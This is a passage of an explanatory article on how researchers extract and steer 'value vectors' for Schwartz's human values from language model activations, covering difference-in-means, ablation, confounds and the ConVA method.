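# Value directions in the residual stream of language models: how they are extracted and what they capture

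## Values, activations and directions

A value vector is a direction in a language model's internal activity that researchers use to represent one human value, such as security or benevolence. They usually run the model on text that expresses the value and on text that does not, average the model's internal state over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the internal state while the model writes makes the model express the value more. Researchers take the list of values from psychology and the method from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. Most of the work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the method requires access to the model's internal state.

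### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, starts by looking up a vector for each token. In GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that vector is a list of 1,024 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in GPT-2 medium, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network) works on one token position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

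m = x + Attention(x)

x′ = m + MLP(m)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, m is the vector between the two blocks, and x′ is the vector the next layer receives. The attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions, and both blocks rescale their input first. The running total is the residual stream, and its state at one layer and one token position is an activation.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) breaks the MLP's update down further, into a sum of fixed output vectors, one per hidden unit, each scaled by how strongly its unit fires. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 hidden units per layer, so its 24 MLP blocks add about 98,000 vectors to the residual stream at every token.

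After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an embedding vector e for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the product, the more likely the token. The effect of adding a vector v at this point is easy to compute. Ignoring a final rescaling, it multiplies each token's weight by exp(e·v). Relative to a token with e·v = 0, the weight of a token with e·v = 2 grows by a factor of about 7.4, and that of a token with e·v = −2 shrinks to about a seventh. One fixed vector can therefore promote one family of words and suppress another. The effects of adding a vector in an earlier layer are harder to trace, because the change affects the computation in every later layer.

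The term "value vector" already has two other meanings. In an attention block, each token position produces a "query", a "key" and a "value", and the value is the content that the block passes on to other positions. Lee and colleagues use "value-vector" for the fixed output vector of an MLP unit, and one of theirs promotes "garbage", "trash" and ruder words. Neither meaning has anything to do with human values, which is what "values" refers to from here on.

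### Concepts as directions

Since the stream is a running sum, it is natural to guess that concepts are among the things being summed. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), which notes that people often invoke the hypothesis informally, offers one way to write it down: if an activation h encodes concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept has its own vector c, then

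h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

On this view, the activation for a cautious reply in French about savings contains a vector for French, one for savings and one for caution. Someone who knew the caution vector could remove it without changing the French.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists several forms of supporting evidence. One is that offsets between word vectors are consistent, so "men" minus "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Another comes from probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations. For instance, the log-odds that a model's output will be in French are close to a linear function of its activation. People also cite steering, where adding a vector to the activations changes the output in the expected way.

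One of these claims can hold without the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best one for producing it. Park and colleagues had to introduce a special way of measuring angles, the "causal inner product", to represent detection and steering in the same geometry (summarised in the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). Most work on value vectors uses ordinary angles.

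There are two more reasons not to assume the hypothesis is true. First, with 1,024 dimensions and a few hundred examples, some linear boundary will separate almost any labelling of the examples, even a random one, so a clean split on the training data is no evidence unless the probe also works on new examples. Second, the hypothesis may hold for the gender of nouns and fail for something as diffuse as benevolence. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which extracts vectors for ten human values, cites a looser form of the hypothesis as motivation, in which concepts occupy approximately linear subspaces. A subspace can have several dimensions. If benevolence needs four, a single vector will miss most of them even if this looser form is true.

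### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering means adding a scaled vector to the activation while the model runs:

a → a + αv

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation a, which gives a + αv. For example, in two dimensions rather than a thousand, if a = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, the steered activation is (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Because v has length 1, the dot product a·v is the amount of a that lies along v, and steering raises it from 2 to 5. The part of a at right angles to v is unchanged.

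Directional ablation removes the component along a direction instead. For a vector u of length 1,

a → a − (a·u)u

With the same a = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component a·u is 2. Subtracting 2u from a gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero. Researchers usually apply this operation at many layers and positions, since a later block could otherwise add the component back.

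Steering with α = −2 would have given the same answer in this example, but only because the activation's component along u happens to be 2. For the activation (−1, 2), whose component along u is 1, steering with α = −2 changes that component to −1, while ablation sets it to 0, leaving (−1.6, 1.2). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation subtracts each activation's own component along u and so erases the differences between activations along that direction.

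Values of α from different papers can't be compared without knowing the length of v and the typical length of an activation. Because each block rescales its input, a very large αv makes everything else in the stream negligible. Ablation has no strength to tune, but using it assumes that zero is the neutral point. If ordinary activations all have a component of about 5 along u, setting it to 0 is a drastic intervention, and any damage that follows may be weak evidence about the concept.

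Lee and colleagues give a simple case of negative steering. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then subtracted a multiple of its weight vector from GPT-2 medium's last layer. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, this reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.6.

### Where the technique came from

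Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in 2018. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's activations on pictures of, say, stripes from its activations on random pictures, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the vector for stripes. They used the vector to explain the network, not to control it, and measured how much a classification of "zebra" depended on that direction.

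The idea of controlling a model by simple subtraction comes partly from *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. The researchers took the network's activations with the cheese present, subtracted its activations on the same maze without the cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. From this result they proposed the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", that equally simple arithmetic could deeply modify properties of a model that matter for alignment. Their hypothetical example for a language model was a "niceness vector".

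Turner, Thiergart and colleagues then did this with language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, running a separate optimisation for each one. Turner and colleagues ran the model on a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference at a chosen layer. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

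Activation addition was first discussed as "algebraic value editing". A later post, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, confirms that the current name replaced that "more theory-laden" one. Critics had objected that it was pretentious to talk of editing a model's values when nobody knew what those were. The objection was a good one, and it is stronger now that researchers extract vectors for named values.

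The difference in activations between a single pair of prompts also reflects much that is specific to those prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of positive and negative examples of a behaviour, then added the result at every token position after the user's prompt. Most value vectors are extracted with methods based on this one.

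### Schwartz's values

Work on value vectors mostly takes its list of values from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: biological needs, social coordination and the survival of groups.

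| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| | Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
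| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

The rows follow the order in which Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so self-direction at the bottom of the table is next to universalism at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible, and one act can often serve both power and achievement, for example. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when the pursuit of novelty undermines tradition. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism is on the border between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

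The circle is a continuum, and Schwartz (2021) says in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that it can be divided into as many values as is useful. A later version of the theory has 19. The theory is unusual in predicting how the values relate to each other as well as what each one is. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tests the predicted relations on vectors from language models.

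The main instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read descriptions of people and say how similar they are to each one, rather than rating abstract values. In the 21-item version used by the European Social Survey, one item for security begins "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings" and adds that he avoids anything that might endanger his safety. Respondents pick one of six answers, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". Longer versions have 40 and 57 items.

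Some people say that every portrait in the PVQ sounds like them, so a raw score doesn't quite measure a value priority. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item scale, therefore recommends subtracting each respondent's average over all items before comparing priorities. A person who gives every portrait a 5 shows no priorities on this measure, however much they seem to care about security. Similarly, if steering a model towards security raises its answers to every item by one point, its centred scores stay the same.

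The human data also fit the circle imperfectly. In GESIS's model of the raw German answers from 2012, power and achievement correlate at 0.98 and stimulation and tradition at −0.36, roughly as the theory predicts. But power and universalism, which should be opposed, correlate at only −0.20, and achievement and benevolence correlate at +0.28, although Schwartz uses them as an example of conflict. Neighbouring values are also hard to separate, and Schwartz reports that the 40-item PVQ distinguished all ten values in only 44% of 97 samples. It would be unreasonable to expect ten distinct directions and perfect opposites in a language model when human answers lack that structure.

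### What a value direction might stand for

Suppose someone writes to a model, "My aunt left me £10,000. How should I spend it?" A vector for the value "security" could represent at least three things about the model's reply.

A value direction could represent a text's topic rather than the value the text supports. For example, a reply might discuss emergency funds and insurance at length, conclude that people overrate them, and recommend that the user go to Patagonia. That reply is about security, but the value it supports is closer to stimulation.

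The direction could represent expression, meaning the reply supports the value or acts on it. "Put six months' rent aside before you do anything else" expresses the value of security. But the model might write this because a system prompt told it to play a nervous accountant. Without the prompt, it might recommend a trip to Patagonia instead.

It could also represent a disposition to choose by the value. For example, a model that books travel for a company might always pay extra for the refundable fare, across clients, languages and phrasings, without ever mentioning safety. A rater who saw only one booking would have nothing to label, because the disposition shows only in the pattern of choices, especially in what the model gives up. This reading is closest to Schwartz's definition, in which values guide selection across situations and have an order of importance.

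A vector can steer a model's output successfully without representing a value. Turner and colleagues made a vector for weddings by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings". At the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. The vector changed what the model wrote about, which is not evidence that the model values marriage. A security vector could work in the same way. If the positive examples mostly mention savings accounts and the negative ones mostly mention holidays, adding the difference will produce replies about savings accounts. Most of those replies will recommend the accounts, so a rater will score them higher on security.

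The PVQ does not settle the matter either, because a model's answer to a questionnaire is also just text. A model that picks "Very much like me" for the man in secure surroundings has expressed security, but it may still spend the £10,000 on flights. Han and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label whether each reply expressed the value, then sorted the replies by those labels. This gives some initial reason to think their vectors represent expression of the value. More evidence is needed to rule out that the vectors represent only the topic, or to show that they represent a disposition to choose in line with the value.

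## Extracting a value vector by subtracting averages

To extract vectors for Schwartz's ten values, Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages relevant to those values from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two datasets of real conversations between people and language models. They then had the model under study answer the messages. Their main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all open-weight chat models.

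For each value, they extracted an "intrinsic" vector from answers the model gave without a system prompt and a "prompted" vector from answers it gave under a system prompt telling it to hold the value. The procedure was otherwise the same.

Because the model writes the answers, the activations come from the kind of text it normally produces. If researchers wrote them, the vector could also reflect how the model processes an unfamiliar style. But researchers can't choose in advance which of the model's answers will express security, so Han and colleagues had to sort whatever the model wrote. Rimsky and colleagues could match each positive example with a negative one.

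### Labelling the answers

Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the answers. They gave it the definition of a value, the user's message and the answer, and had it choose one of five labels from "Strongly Opposes" to "Strongly Aligns". They instructed it to judge the intent, actions and attitudes in the answer, and not to rely on phrases like "I value". They then used these labels to divide the answers into an expressed set and an unexpressed set for each value.

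They give an example from each set for achievement. In the expressed set, a user asked how to increase their salary, and the model recommended certifications, negotiation and promotions. In the unexpressed set, a user wanted to stop measuring their self-worth by their productivity, and the model replied that a person's value doesn't depend on output.

The second answer argues against judging oneself by achievement, so the unexpressed set is not a neutral baseline, and the vector points partly from rejecting the value to supporting it. The two answers also respond to very different questions, and averaging won't necessarily remove that difference.

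To check the labels, three people judged 300 items. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 91.5% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance, however. If 90% of the answers expressed benevolence, a labeller who always said "yes" would be right 90% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between several raters, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the raters use each label. Kappa for the three people was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.83). If the two labels were equally common, Pₑ would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean two people agreed on 87.5% of answers. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

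Agreement was highest for universalism (98.3%) and lowest for self-direction (85.0%). The lower figure is not enough evidence to call self-direction badly labelled.

Each person's score for each value is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 answers per value. The gap between the two would then be two or three answers per person.

Occasional wrong labels do little harm if they are random. If 8.5% of the answers in each set belong in the other, and are typical of the set they belong in, each average moves 8.5% of the way towards the other. The difference between the averages shrinks to 83% of its true size but keeps its direction. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the direction. For example, if GPT-4o-mini tended to count any mention of insurance as security, the wrongly labelled answers would all mention insurance, and the vector would shift towards insurance. An agreement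 rate of 91.5% could result from either kind of error.

### The subtraction

For each answer r, Han and colleagues take the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens. If the answer has n tokens with activations a₁ to aₙ, the average is

ā(r) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

The value vector at that layer is the difference in means:

v = (mean of ā(r) over the expressed set) − (mean of ā(r) over the unexpressed set)

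Repeating the subtraction at each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers gives 280 intrinsic vectors for the ten values. Every answer counts equally, whatever its length, so a token in a 20-token answer has 20 times the weight of a token in a 400-token answer.

Suppose there are only four answers, and each averaged activation has three coordinates:

| Answer | Set | Averaged activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expressed | (4, 1, 2) |
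| 2 | Expressed | (6, 3, 2) |
| 3 | Unexpressed | (1, 2, 2) |
| 4 | Unexpressed | (3, 0, 2) |

The expressed answers average (5, 2, 2) and the unexpressed ones average (2, 1, 2), so v = (3, 1, 0). The third coordinate is 2 for every answer, so the subtraction removes it. It might represent something all the answers share, such as being in English. The first coordinate separates the two sets completely.

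The second coordinate is less clear. Its values are 1 and 3 for the expressed answers and 2 and 0 for the unexpressed ones, so the averages differ by 1, which could easily be due to chance. If answers vary along a coordinate with standard deviation σ, and each set contains n answers, the typical difference due to chance is about σ√(2/n). That is σ for two answers per set, but only 0.02σ for 5,000. A large dataset therefore removes most of the noise, but it doesn't remove anything that regularly accompanies the label.

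The same formula covers matched pairs, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages. Han and colleagues use the same arithmetic as Rimsky and colleagues but choose their examples differently.

### What the length means

The length of v is the distance between the two averages, which in the example is √10, or about 3.2. Han and colleagues don't rescale the vector before steering, so the strength α is the size of the shift in multiples of that distance. Steering with α = 1 moves the unexpressed average (2, 1, 2) to the expressed average (5, 2, 2), and α = 4 moves it to (14, 5, 2), far beyond any of the four answers. Activations at single tokens probably vary much more than averages over whole answers, so a strength of 4 may be less extreme than it looks here, though it is still an extrapolation from the data.

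The length of a value vector depends on every difference between the two sets of answers, so a longer vector doesn't necessarily mean that the value is stronger in the model. If the unexpressed set for power contained more answers opposed to power and fewer unrelated to it, the vector would probably be longer, even for the same model.

Lengths at different layers are not directly comparable either. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the length of the activation grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, and that other models also show exponential growth. At that rate the length doubles in about 16 layers, so a vector of fixed length becomes half as large relative to the activation. Leaving v unscaled may partly compensate for this, since the gap between the two averages is likely to grow with the activations. A vector rescaled to length 1 would need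 a larger α in later layers to keep the same relative size.

### Which tokens to average

Averaging over the whole answer discards the order of the tokens, and the value might be easier to detect at particular points. Han and colleagues therefore recomputed the vectors from only the first five, middle five or last five tokens of each answer. They steered with each vector at a strength of 5 and measured the change in the average PVQ score, which is on a six-point scale. These are the changes for the intrinsic vectors:

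| Tokens averaged | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.43 | +1.42 |
| First five | +2.10 | −0.12 |
| Middle five | +0.13 | −1.41 |
| Last five | +0.96 | −1.34 |

The all-token vector does best on both models. On Llama, the vectors from all three short spans lower the score. The prompted vectors give similar results, except that the one from the first five tokens raises the score by 0.62 on Llama. Han and colleagues conclude that information about the value is spread across the whole answer.

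The Qwen result fits this conclusion less well than the Llama result. In Qwen, the first five tokens alone give 86% of the all-token effect. The model has hardly begun to recommend anything by then, and the activations there can depend only on the user's message and those few tokens. Much of what makes the Qwen vector effective may therefore already be present in the question, or in how the model is about to answer it.

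Using one strength for all four vectors is also a problem. The vectors are unscaled, so those from short spans may be longer or shorter than the all-token vector, and the same α would then push the activations by different amounts. Too large a push can reverse the effect of a good direction. When Han and colleagues steered Llama with the intrinsic vectors on a Chinese translation of the PVQ, a strength of 2 raised the score by 1.20, while a strength of 4 lowered it by 0.29. The negative scores for short spans could therefore come from bad directions or from excessive strength. Rescaling the four vectors to the same length, or trying several strengths for each, would help separate these explanations.

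All-token averaging is still the sensible default on these results. The claim about where the information is located needs more support.

### Why use the difference in means?

Subtracting averages ignores how the activations vary within each set, which makes it look crude next to training a classifier. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gave a mathematical argument for it in a 2023 post, *Diff-in-means concept editing is worst-case optimal*. Han and colleagues cite the post in support of their method.

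Suppose the model represents a concept in such a way that a linear function can read it off the activation x:

η(x) = β·x + c

β is unknown. Adding αu to the activation changes this readout by α(β·u), so for positive α, steering along u raises the readout if β·u is positive. Belrose makes one weak assumption, that the readout predicts the labels in the dataset better than a constant guess, which gives every example the same score.

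"Better" here means a lower loss, which is a measure of prediction error. The loss must be convex (its graph curves upwards or is straight) and must never increase when the readout moves towards the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, meets both conditions.

Let δ be the difference in means. Belrose proves that β·δ must be positive, by supposing that it is zero or negative and deriving a contradiction:

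1. β·δ equals the average readout on the positive examples minus the average readout on the negative ones. If it is zero or negative, the positive examples have an average readout no higher than that of the negative examples.
2. Replace the readout of every positive example with the positive average, and do the same for the negative examples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. This replacement therefore cannot increase the loss.
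3. Replace both averages with the overall average, which lies between them. The readout of the positive examples rises or stays the same, and that of the negative examples falls or stays the same. Again, the loss cannot increase.
4. Every example now has the same readout, which amounts to a constant guess. The original readout must have done no better than this, which contradicts the assumption.

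The four answers above illustrate the result for β = (1, −3, 0), which is perpendicular to v = (3, 1, 0). The readouts are 1 and −3 for the expressed answers and −5 and 3 for the unexpressed ones, so both sets average −1. Rescaling this readout or shifting it by a constant cannot make it beat a constant guess on cross-entropy. It can still beat a constant guess on accuracy, since a threshold of −4 classifies three of the four answers correctly. The theorem does not cover accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss.

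Belrose also proves the converse, that any β whose inner product with δ is positive can beat a constant guess after rescaling and adding a constant. The assumption therefore rules out only half of the possible directions for β.

Only the direction of the difference in means is guaranteed to raise the readout when we steer along it, because any other direction has a negative product with some β in the open half. In the example, steering along (1, 0, 0) can lower the readout even though the first coordinate separates the sets completely. If β = (−1, 4, 0), its product with (1, 0, 0) is −1 and its product with v is −3 + 4 = 1, so steering along (1, 0, 0) lowers the readout, while steering along v raises it.

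The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. Steering along δ would hardly change a readout that is almost at right angles to it. Han and colleagues correctly describe the difference in means as having the largest guaranteed effect of any fixed vector, but that effect can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Directional ablation removes the component along δ from every activation, which makes the two averages identical. By the theorem, no linear readout at that layer can then beat a constant guess on such a loss, though a non-linear one still might.

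### What the argument leaves open

The theorem concerns the labels in the dataset, however they were produced. Belrose allows for noisy or mistaken labels, and for a model that uses a different concept correlated with the intended one. This is an advantage for steering, because adding δ moves the model's own concept in the right direction as long as the readout for that concept also predicts the labels better than a constant guess.

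The proof does not single out the concept that the researchers named the vector after, which is a serious limitation for interpretation. If answers with the security label mention savings accounts more often, a readout for savings accounts could also beat a constant guess, and the theorem would give it the same guarantee as a readout for security.

The argument also doesn't show that later layers use any such readout. Many linear functions of an activation with thousands of dimensions may predict the labels, and the rest of the model may depend on none of them. Later blocks also rescale their input and apply non-linear functions to it, so a large change to the activation may have effects that no linear readout would predict.

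Researchers have to test experimentally whether a direction affects the model. Han and colleagues found that their difference-in-means vectors steered the model more strongly than the weight vectors of probes trained on the same activations, which gives the method some empirical support as well.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Extraction gives a vector at every layer but does not determine where to add one or how strongly. Han and colleagues chose both with a grid search over layers and strengths, looking for the settings that most increased the target value's score on the PVQ. To limit damage to the model, they used the largest coefficient that lowered its score by fewer than 5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, this coefficient was α = 4.

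The best strength can differ between vectors even on the same model. On the English PVQ, raising α from 2 to 4 increased the gain with Llama's intrinsic vectors from 1.22 to 1.54 points but reduced the gain with its prompted vectors from 1.73 to 1.02. The MMLU limit is a useful safeguard, but a model could presumably still answer multiple-choice questions correctly while its longer answers became repetitive or strange.

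The search mostly selected middle layers in the two larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the intrinsic vectors for nine values worked best between layers 12 and 14, and the security vector worked best at layer 8. Llama's best layers were between 11 and 14. This may be because early activations still mostly reflect individual tokens, while few blocks remain to process a change made near the end.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layers are scattered. The intrinsic vectors are at layer 0 for conformity, layer 3 for self-direction and layer 16 for power. The prompted vector for self-direction is at layer 27, the last. The small model may handle each value at a different depth, or it may be that no layer works especially well and the search's choices reflect noise.

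Choosing the best of many settings inflates the result. Suppose steering had no effect and the score at each of 28 layers varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best layer would still show a gain of about 0.4 points on average. Chance variation of that size could not explain Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 2.43, but it is a bigger concern for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose intrinsic vectors raised the English PVQ score by 0.80 at α = 2 and lowered the scores in the four other languages. Tests that were not used to choose the settings give better evidence of how well a vector works.

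The search also uses raw PVQ scores rather than centred ones, so it would not distinguish a vector that made the model agree with every portrait from one that changed its value priorities.

The best layer for steering is not always the layer Han and colleagues use to compare values. They compare all ten values at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, but steer with the intrinsic security vector from layer 8. The vectors from these two layers are different, so successful steering with the layer 8 vector is only indirect evidence about the layer 14 vector.

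## What the contrast set and the classifier put into the vector

A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, even if it is unrelated to the value. A feature that tends to accompany the label without being part of the value is a confound. Suppose the value is security, and 80% of the answers that express it are about money, compared with 30% of the other answers. Suppose also that being about money raises one coordinate of an answer's averaged activation by 2. Money then adds an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to that coordinate in the answers that express security and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in the others, so it adds 1.0 to that coordinate of the difference vector.

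Collecting more answers reduces the random error but doesn't remove the confound. With ten answers per set, chance might produce shares of 90% and 20%, and the vector's money coordinate would be 1.4. With 10,000 per set, the shares would be very close to 80% and 30%, and the coordinate would be almost exactly 1.0. Steering with α = 4 would then add 4.0 along the money coordinate, twice the difference between an answer about money and an answer about something else.

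More generally, suppose that the effects of features add up, that feature k shifts the activation by a vector dₖ, and that it occurs in a share pₖ of the expressed set and qₖ of the unexpressed set. Then

v = (p₁ − q₁)d₁ + (p₂ − q₂)d₂ + …

The value is one term in this sum. A confound drops out only if it is equally common in both sets.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures how much a skewed mix of topics can damage a steering vector. For ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the researchers built one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. They extracted vectors by grand-mean centring, a method similar to the difference in means. The steering score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data. The cosine similarity between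 the vector and the topic direction, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, reached 0.849. When the researchers used topic labels to remove the topic direction, the score on the skewed data rose to 0.583, so the data still contained a good steering direction that the topic had obscured. A 90% skew is extreme, but researchers won't always know which topic direction to remove.

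### Answers to different questions

Han and colleagues argue that averaging over many diverse prompts isolates directions consistently associated with expressing the value. But if a topic comes up more often in one set than in the other, it is also consistently associated with the value, so averaging does not remove it.

Their two examples for achievement, one about getting a raise and one about separating self-worth from productivity, show how this might happen. Nearly any helpful answer to the first question will support achievement, so the question largely determines the label. If this pattern recurs across the dataset, the achievement vector points partly from questions about burnout to questions about careers. Two examples can't establish how common the pattern is, but a simple count of the topics in each set could.

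A similar problem affects vectors for reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that label pairs of sentences "entailment" or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, the model had almost always output "contradiction" when it succeeded and "entailment" when it failed. A vector computed from successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one label, and steering with it may simply override the model's answer. One proposed remedy is to balance the classes within the success and failure sets so that the label direction cancels.

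For values, researchers could sample several answers to each question and keep only the questions that produced some answers that express the value and some that don't. Anything that the question alone determines would then be equally common in both sets. But this would discard questions like the one about salary, and might leave too few for some values.

### Matched pairs for "security"

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found a clear case of confounding in sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They first asked the model for 100 sentences promoting a value and 100 resisting it. For security, the positive sentences were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", while the negative ones used words like "social", "individual" and "policies". Of the 25 most frequent context words in the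 positive set, 22 were unique to it. A classifier trained on these sentences could separate them quite well by detecting mentions of computers and banking.

Their method, ConVA (for "controlled value vector activation"), first replaces this data with matched pairs. GPT-4o wrote 25 positive examples in each of four formats (sentences and questions, each in the first and third person). It then wrote a counterpart to each example in which the character acts against the value, keeping the setting and grammar as similar as possible. A made-up pair for security might be "I saved six months' rent before I booked the trip" and "I booked the trip before I saved any rent". Jin and colleagues also told GPT-4o to justify the character's behaviour in the negative version, which should stop the vector from encoding disapproval.

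Three people checked ten pairs for each value and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of the texts suitable. In the new security data, the positive and negative sets shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, including "financial" and "family". The other frequent words included "safe" and "secure" in the positive set and "freely" and "unpredictability" in the negative set.

This is a large improvement, but counting words is a crude test of matching because it wouldn't detect differences in tone, for example. The matched data also can't separate the value from its vocabulary, since the word "safe" still appears mostly on one side.

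Jin and colleagues also check which tokens each vector promotes when the model decodes it as a final activation. On Llama-3-8B, the achievement vector promotes "perseverance" and "persistence", and the hedonism vector promotes "indulge" and "gourmet". Other results are less reassuring. The top tokens for security include "Installing" and "/security", which suggest software, and those for benevolence are mostly variants of "volunteer". Universalism yields "universal" several times, which is closer to the value's name than to tolerance or the protection of nature. These vectors also come from layer 31, at the end of the model, where ConVA doesn't steer, so they are only indirect evidence about the vectors it uses.

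The 100 pairs may be barely enough for some values. When Jin and colleagues removed 20% of the data on Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked as well as before for hedonism and stimulation, but its success rate fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power. Losing just 20 pairs had a large effect on some values, so adding 100 more might improve the vectors considerably.

### How ConVA sets the strength

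ConVA trains a probe on the activations of the positive and negative texts at each layer. For an activation e, the probe gives

P(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The boundary between the two predicted classes is the set of points where w·e + b = 0. The value vector is the unit vector at right angles to this boundary:

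v = w/|w|

Earlier methods added the same multiple of the vector to every activation. ConVA instead finds the smallest shift ε for which the probe gives the shifted activation a probability of at least P₀, a threshold that the researchers choose. The condition is

sigmoid(w·(e + εv) + b) ≥ P₀

Applying the inverse of the sigmoid to both sides gives

w·e + ε(w·v) + b ≥ ln(P₀/(1 − P₀))

Since v = w/|w|, the product w·v is just |w|. If the activation is below the threshold, the smallest sufficient shift is therefore

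ε = [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·e − b] / |w|

If the activation already meets the threshold, ε is zero.

If w = (3, 4), b = −2 and e = (1, −1), the score is 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues set P₀ to 0.975 for security, which requires a score of ln(39), or about 3.66. The length of w is 5, so the shift is ε = (3.66 + 3)/5 ≈ 1.33. Shifting e by this amount along v = (0.6, 0.8) gives a steered activation of about (1.80, 0.07), which has the required score of 3.66. An activation that started with a score of 2 would need a shift of 0.33.

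ConVA gives every activation below the threshold the same component along v. This resembles directional ablation, except that ConVA sets the component to a high value instead of zero and leaves activations above the threshold unchanged.

The formula removes the need to search for a strength directly, but someone still has to choose the threshold P₀. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the thresholds range from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security. Jin and colleagues describe a search range that extends to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ for some models and values. A threshold of 0.9 requires a score of 2.2, while 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ requires about 34.5, so the "minimal" change can still be very large. P₀ is also not a reliable measure of the probability that a text expresses the value. When a probe separates its training data perfectly, as is likely with only 200 examples, its confidence depends heavily on how strongly training penalises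 large weights.

ConVA repeats this step at every token position and at many layers, in order. It skips layers where the probe's accuracy on test data falls below a cut-off (Jin and colleagues report that 0.9 works well) and the last five layers, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

Finally, an existing classifier that detects human values in text acts as a gate, determining whether to steer at all. It scores the user's prompt for relevance to the value, and if the score is below a second threshold, the model runs unsteered. This threshold also varies by value, from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. Because the gate is separate from the model under study, its performance is not evidence of how the model represents values.

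### How well ConVA controls the answers

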